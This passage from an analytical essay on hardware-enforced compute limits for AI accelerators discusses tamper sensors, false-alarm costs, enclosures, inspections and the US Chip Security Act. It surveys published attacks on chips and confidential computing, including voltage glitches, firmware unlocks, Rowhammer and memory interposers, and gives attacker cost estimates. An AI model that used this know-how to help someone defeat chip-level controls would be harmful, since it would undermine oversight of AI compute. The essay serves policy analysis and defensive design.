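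This is the closest case to the threat that a compute limit would face, because an owner used a voltage glitch to get more computing out of a data-centre chip than its manufacturer had allowed. However, it did not test on-chip sensors, and TechRadar mentions none on the card. It also involved a permanent setting, so one success per card was enough. A licence that expired every half-day would force the attacker to repeat the work, unless a stored setting could switch off the licence check.

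### What an alarm should trigger

A harsher response deters attackers more, but it also makes each false alarm more damaging. The table compares four responses for the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators with 274 false alarms a day (one a year per chip). The last column gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, assuming for illustration that resetting one chip stops the whole training run for ten minutes and that the operator will accept losing 1% of its running time, sending 1% of its chips away for new keys each year, or losing 0.1% of them for good.

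| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost of 274 false alarms a day | Acceptable rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset that leaves allowances intact | A short delay | Training makes no progress | One in 190 years |
| Reset that clears all allowances | Every block unlocked so far | The same, and 274 chips a day need new licences | One in 190 years |
| Erasing keys | The ability to sign reports, and possibly to start the chip | 100,000 chips a year need new keys | One in 100 years |
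| Permanent disabling | The chip | 274 chips lost a day | One in 1,000 years |

Even a plain reset is disruptive because the chips in a training run depend on each other. If each of 274 daily resets took ten minutes, the run would lose 2,740 minutes a day, more than the 1,440 available. The lost time depends heavily on how fast the cluster recovers. If a spare chip could take over in ten seconds, one false alarm per chip every three years would be acceptable.

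Clearing the allowances keeps few chips out of use as long as new licences arrive quickly. With a one-hour wait, about 11 of the 100,000 chips would be out of use at any time. With a one-day wait, perhaps because someone has to carry licences into a disconnected data centre, it would be 274, or under 0.3%. For Petrie's blocks, clearing the allowances seems the best response to a single alarm, because it removes the attacker's progress and does an honest user no lasting harm.

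Erasing keys has no effect on a block that stores none. It would stop an accelerator with a guarantee processor only if the chip needed one of the erased keys to start. O'Gara and colleagues mention this option and say some commercial security modules already work this way. After a false alarm, an honest owner would have to return the chip to a trusted facility.

O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to permanently disable a chip, from blowing fuses and deleting calibration data to cracking the silicon or burning a thin reactive layer on its surface. The chip would need stored energy to do this, since an attacker could cut the power as soon as an alarm went off. Kate argues that blowing a fuse should only ever add restrictions, because nobody can reverse it, whereas on the A100 blowing more fuses could remove restrictions.

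A chip could also become stricter as alarms accumulate, for example by clearing its allowances after each alarm and disabling itself after five in one day. If false alarms were independent and came once a year per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose one this way about once in 20 million years. But switching noise comes in bursts, so the chip would have to treat a burst as one alarm, and an attacker might be able to hide several attempts inside it. An attacker could also stop after the fourth alarm each day. With 10,000 chips, the attacker could make 40,000 detected attempts a day without losing a chip, plus any number of undetected ones. The chip would also have to keep the count in memory that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't rewrite.

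### Attacks that the sensors would miss

Some ways around a compute limit leave the supply voltage and the clock undisturbed. They differ between the designs:

| Design | What on-chip sensors might detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in the firmware | A glitch during the check that the firmware is genuine | A flaw in firmware that the manufacturer has signed, or a false reading from a performance counter |
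| Security blocks | Glitches and laser pulses that affect the blocks | Circuit edits made with the power off, work routed around the blocks, a backdoor in the design, or theft of the authoriser's key |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Glitches near the processor | A software flaw, a false count from the accelerator, or attacks on memory and links outside the enclosure |
| Limits on communication | A glitch in the circuit that enforces the limit | Traffic over a connection that the limit does not cover, or training methods that need little bandwidth |

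Firmware flaws are the most common of these in practice. Before Kate's attack, other people had unlocked much of the CMP 170HX's hidden memory with software alone. The software built on research that had defeated a protection in the GPU's security processor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that the price of used cards then rose from about $250 to more than $1,000.

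Nvidia's consumer cards are an even closer parallel because Nvidia had limited one type of matrix calculation used in AI to half speed on several generations of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, a firmware exploit removed the limit and doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate from about 166 to 332 trillion operations a second. Real programs gained less, and chatbots produced text at about the same speed as before. But the exploit required no physical tampering, so even a perfect glitch detector would not have detected it.

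Security blocks would avoid many of these problems because their logic is fixed in the silicon. Redundancy also protects them well against circuit editing, even without sensors. Editing 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take 100 million edits. Even at a very optimistic one minute per edit, an attacker with a single machine would need 190 years. Petrie proposes placing the security circuits right next to the essential logic, so that a small editing mistake would damage the chip. To defeat a guarantee processor, by contrast, an attacker might need only one successful bypass per chip, or 10,000 in total.

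Ansari agrees that editing thousands of chips individually is implausible, even for a state, and considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat. A single backdoor would affect a whole production run, and the sensors would register it as part of the normal circuit. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

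The guarantee processor also depends on other parts outside its own silicon. If it keeps data in ordinary memory, errors there could change its records or software without anyone touching the processor. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) describes GPUThor, an attack that causes memory errors on Nvidia workstation GPUs. Such attacks use only software, and this one worked despite the error correction Nvidia had recommended as protection. Memory inside the enclosure would still be vulnerable, because the program causing the errors runs on the accelerator itself.

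### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which has some of the same aims as a guarantee processor. It lets customers run programs on someone else's computer without the operator being able to read or change their data. The programs run in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for an attestation, a signed report of which software is running there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version that covers the processor, the GPUs and the fast links between them. The earlier versions in Ansari's survey did not yet support work on several GPUs.

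A regulator could use attestation to check that an accelerator is running its licensing firmware, but only if the owner could not forge the attestation report. Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026 have shown that owners can forge these reports.

The 2025 attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all used an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the current type. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) cites a description of TEE.fail as cheap, simple and complete within three minutes, although the attacker must also control the computer's operating system. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to compromise Nvidia's version of the protections too, which allowed AI programs to run without them. Someone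 with such keys might persuade a regulator that a chip was enforcing its limit when it was not.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack in which an inexpensive interposer stops some data from reaching memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old value still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the attack could forge attestations. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes, and it is harder to notice than earlier interposers for this type of memory because it runs at the memory's full speed.

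A guarantee processor that stored its operation count in external memory could end up reading an earlier, lower count, which is similar to reusing an old licence. Petrie's main blocks are much less exposed, because they keep their allowances on the chip and each licence works with only one random number.

These attacks target the connection to memory without needing to disturb the processor's supply voltage or clock, so a glitch detector in the processor would probably miss them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness in memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted result for the same data at the same address. Fixing this requires new hardware. An earlier Intel system for consumer computers resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write, so the weakness is a design choice that manufacturers could reverse.

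An accelerator's own memory is harder to reach because it sits inside the chip's package. But Nvidia's protection also relies on an attestation from the server's main processor, whose memory is on the motherboard. Attackers can sometimes forge that attestation with software alone. Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers, did so without physical access and with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an AMD server processor. The paper also notes that attacks on memory generally require less of an attacker than fault injection does.

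The manufacturers do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that these attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a related attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists opening the package to probe its memory or internal connections among the attacks excluded for Nvidia's GPUs.

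AMD has made at least one exception. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and lies outside the company's threat model, but AMD released updates for it anyway. The attack exploited firmware, which a manufacturer can change after selling the chip.

Research on AI attestation often adopts these exclusions. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about how a large model was trained or used, excludes both interposers and the physical swapping of GPUs from its threat model. The threat model for a compute limit would have to include both, since the accelerator's owner can do either.

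Whether the exclusions are reasonable depends on who owns the building. *TEE Anchor* points out that interposers require access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre offers some protection. Schneier objects that these systems are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes an awkward arrangement in which customers don't have to trust the cloud company's software but must trust the same company not to attack the hardware, including by voltage glitching. Customers may accept this because a cloud company caught attacking its own servers would lose their business. A regulator enforcing a compute limit has less reason to accept it, because the limit restrains the same company that guards the building.

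## How much tamper protection does a compute limit need, and what can add to the sensors?

A compute limit doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. It has to make unlocking thousands of accelerators cost more than it gains, or ensure that someone finds out in time to act. Either goal is harder against some attackers than others. Ansari distinguishes three kinds:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Protection needed, according to Ansari |
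|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly software attacks, such as altered firmware, disguised workloads and flaws in the licence check | Signed firmware and secure boot, which leading accelerators already have in some form |
| Well-funded non-state groups in countries that tolerate them | Voltage glitches and key extraction, on selected chips | Enough to make evasion cost more than compliance |
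| States | Circuit editing, probing and reverse engineering in specialised laboratories, or a backdoor added during design or manufacture | Enough for an inspector to detect the attack afterwards |

The first row is probably too optimistic. Any commercial AI developer could afford a voltage glitch like the one Kate used on Nvidia's mining cards. Fear of the law may deter such a firm more than the difficulty of the attack does.

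O'Gara and colleagues use a different classification, from a 2024 paper by Aarne and colleagues, based on how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. Attackers' attitude to discovery matters as much as their budget, because tamper evidence deters only those who fear the consequences of being caught.

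### The price of unlocking a chip

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie doesn't give a cost per chip, but that budget spread over 10,000 chips is about $100,000 each.

That is more than twice the price of a new accelerator. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one company imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The average is about $45,000 per chip. If the attacker also has to buy the chips with the $1 billion, about $55,000 per chip remains for unlocking them.

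An attacker who can reuse a method pays much less per chip. The average cost is

$$C = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

where $F$ is the cost of developing the method, $n$ the number of chips and $v$ the cost of applying it to each one. Suppose development costs $50 million and each chip then takes $1,000 of work. Unlocking a single chip costs just over $50 million, but unlocking 10,000 costs only $6,000 each. Making the method twice as expensive to develop would raise that to $11,000, still far below $100,000. At this scale, a defence has to make every chip laborious to attack.

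Existing attacks suggest that this is difficult. Kate's attack took up to 48 hours per card. At an assumed $200 an hour for a technician and equipment, that is at most $9,600 a card, or $96 million for 10,000. IOActive's ion-beam attack on the RP2350 was much slower, taking several days at $400 to $600 an hour. Three full days would cost about $29,000 to $43,000 per chip, which is still within the budget. An accelerator's smaller transistors would probably make such work slower and more expensive, but nobody has published a cost for attacking one of the proposed security blocks.

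Destroying chips that detect an attack would raise the attacker's costs faster. If a share $q$ of attacked chips end up disabled, the attacker loses $q/(1-q)$ chips for each one unlocked. At $45,000 per chip, losing two out of every three adds $90,000 to the cost of each unlocked chip, and losing nine out of ten adds $405,000. But honest owners would accept this only if false alarms were very rare.

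The manufacturer can also limit how often an attacker reuses a method. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. If each generation fixes the last one's known weaknesses, the attacker has to pay to develop a new method. Using several designs has a similar effect. In the earlier example, splitting the 10,000 chips equally among five designs, each needing its own $50 million method, would raise the attacker's cost from $6,000 to $26,000 per chip.

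More tamper protection also stops helping once unlocking a restricted accelerator costs an attacker more than buying an equally capable one without a compute limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing more and more unrestricted chips, so each year of delay in adding limits gives attackers more of them to buy.

### Prevention or evidence?

The case for Petrie's approach is strongest for stolen and smuggled chips. Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, so they might never see evidence that its chips were tampered with. But a chip that stops working without a new licence is of little use to a thief, wherever it is. Besides using many blocks, Petrie suggests placing some in hard-to-reach parts of the package, such as inside a stack of memory chips, and adding a conventional secure enclosure.

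Ansari focuses more on a treaty between states. A government with its own chip laboratories may well be able to defeat the protection on an individual accelerator, but it has a reason to avoid being caught if it wants other countries to keep to the treaty. Ansari therefore recommends the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips, and the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

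O'Gara and colleagues would set different requirements for different settings. A regulator could then start with cooperative companies, using existing protection, while engineers develop something stronger. But a cloud company may buy an accelerator legally and sell it to a smuggler a year later, when nobody can add thousands of security blocks to it. The manufacturer would therefore have to design for the most hostile setting in which many of its chips are likely to end up.

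Others doubt that hardware enforcement is ready for any hostile setting. According to the RAND report that proposed offline licensing, which Ansari quotes, existing security features on the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The report also calls for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands. In a 2024 paper that Ansari cites, Sastry and colleagues describe remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". The later attacks on the RP2350, Nvidia's mining cards and confidential computing have mostly supported this caution. Ansari shares some of that caution and wants governments to fund the research before they write laws that depend on the result.

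Waiting could also make a mandate impractical. Ansari expects development and widespread deployment to take six to eight years or more, so work that began now would finish in 2032 at the earliest. A mandate is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this could stop being true between 2032 and 2036.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Petrie expects attacks on thousands of separate blocks to be too laborious to repeat across many chips, while the RAND report calls for more evidence that any such mechanism can survive in an attacker's possession. A manufacturer could get evidence by building a test chip and paying outsiders to break it, as Raspberry Pi did.

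Which standard to require depends on the type of danger, and no experiment can settle the choice. If one unauthorised training run could do irreversible harm, only prevention is good enough, because discovering the run six months later would be too late. If the danger comes from years of evasion, reliable evidence may be enough. I expect the same government to want prevention for some uses of AI and accept evidence for others.

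### Tamper-responsive enclosures

On-chip sensors can't detect someone opening the package while the power is off, but an enclosure with its own power source can. The usual design surrounds the device with a mesh of fine conductive tracks. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, such as resistance and capacitance. Drilling through the mesh breaks a track or changes these measurements, and the circuit then erases the device's keys.

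A newer version needs no battery. Manufacturing makes each mesh slightly different, and these differences can act as a fingerprint, known as a physical unclonable function. When the device starts, it measures the mesh and calculates a cryptographic key from the result. It doesn't store the key while the power is off. If someone drills through the mesh during that time, the measurements give the wrong key, and the device can't decrypt its data. O'Gara and colleagues explain that after the device has calculated its key, the same circuit can switch to detecting intrusions. As with key erasure, a wrong key stops the accelerator only if it needs the encrypted data to start.

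The American standard FIPS 140-3 grades devices that store and use cryptographic keys at four levels:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against fault injection |

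O'Gara and colleagues suggest a standard for AI hardware similar to Levels 3 and 4, with added requirements for side channels and for high-performance chips.

Heat is the main obstacle. Plastic film, the usual base for a flexible mesh, conducts heat poorly. If a film 0.1 millimetres thick lay between a 700-watt accelerator and its cooling plate, the temperature difference across it would be

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,t}{k\,A} = \frac{700 \times 0.0001}{0.2 \times 0.0008} \approx 440\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

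where $P$ is the power in watts, $t$ the thickness in metres, $k$ the film's thermal conductivity (about 0.2 watts per metre per degree) and $A$ the chip's area in square metres. The chip would fail long before it got that hot. The mesh would have to surround the chip and its cooling plate together, with pipes carrying coolant through the boundary. Every pipe is a possible way in for a tool.

Temperature also disturbs the measurements. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per °C, so a mesh's resistance rises by about 24% when it warms from 20 to 80 °C. A broken track would still be obvious, but the circuit would need to correct for temperature to detect a small hole. A fingerprint is harder still, because it has to produce the same key whether the chip is hot or cold, but a different key after slight damage.

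The accelerator's connections have to cross the boundary as well. At 100 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, the H100's 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic needs 72 pairs. At that speed, the shape and spacing of the wires affect the signal, which limits how designers can route them through a mesh. Power is easier to bring in. If the voltage regulators are inside the boundary, the supply can enter at 48 volts and about 15 amps, but the regulators then add heat inside it.

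A larger enclosure could hold a whole server or rack, so the fast connections would cross fewer boundaries. O'Gara and colleagues describe a possible sensor that broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. But a sealed rack is hard to repair, and one false alarm could erase the keys of every accelerator in it. Most research on tamper protection has focused on small, low-power devices such as smartcards, and O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that existing techniques had not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips.

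### Random inspection

Inspectors don't need to examine every accelerator. If they choose $n$ chips at random from a much larger fleet of $N$, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is about

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{dk}{N}\right)^n$$

where $k$ is the number of tampered chips and $d$ the chance that an inspector recognises one. For 300 inspections in a fleet of 100,000, the results are:

| Tampered chips | Inspectors recognise all of them | Inspectors recognise half |
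|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Inspection therefore works best against large-scale evasion, which a compute limit most needs to stop. But if an attack leaves no trace, which may be true of a brief voltage glitch, $d$ is zero and inspection cannot find it.

On-chip sensors could fill this gap by recording each alarm in one-way memory for an inspector to read later. A false alarm would then do the owner little harm, so the manufacturer could make the sensors more sensitive. If a chip that nobody has tampered with averages one random false alarm a year, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 1 in 9 million. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts might set off more than ten within seconds. Bursts of switching noise would require a higher threshold, and the memory would need protection because an attacker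 could try to disable it.

Some evidence is expensive to collect. Cross-section analysis, which Ansari mentions, requires cutting a chip open. Doing this to 300 accelerators at $45,000 each would destroy $13.5 million of hardware, though that is only 0.3% of the fleet's value.

Inspectors also have to see the right chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. In recent cases, smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors "dummy servers" and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often left inspections to local salespeople, who had an interest in making sales, and prosecutors have accused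 some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

A reliable system would therefore need independent inspectors, a register of every chip, and a way for each chip to prove its identity without a label. It would also have to treat missing chips as evidence of tampering, because otherwise an owner could hide the tampered ones. Ansari reports that regular inspections of data centres face no technological obstacle but take a lot of labour. The strictest proposed audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

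### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't, but it would not limit how much they compute.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic on-site audits also qualify, so tamper-resistant hardware is optional.

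On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill will also include two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, and that all three measures changed minimally. Together they would tighten restrictions on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The final text was not yet public that day, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

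CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act that left performance throttling to a later feasibility study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) likewise says the Act would let the authorities find a smuggled chip but not switch it off.

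A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that whatever sent it is no more than 750 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But the timing only locates the key that signs the reply, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in an approved country and take the chip elsewhere. Location checks therefore need tamper protection as well.

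The industry has objected that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Freedom Bunker relays a Semafor report that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology, which would be easy to fool.

Nvidia may have taken a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for this claim.

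Nvidia's public actions make it easier to believe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already work on the H100. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

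Locating a chip is much less contentious than stopping it. In 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. A compute limit would face the same objection, because anyone who stole the authoriser's key or found a flaw in the limit might be able to shut down other people's chips.

Foster wants to go further anyway. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster now plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its operating licence before going online. Such a law would require much of the hardware that a compute limit needs, but a licence that only permits a chip to operate would not cap how much the chip computes.
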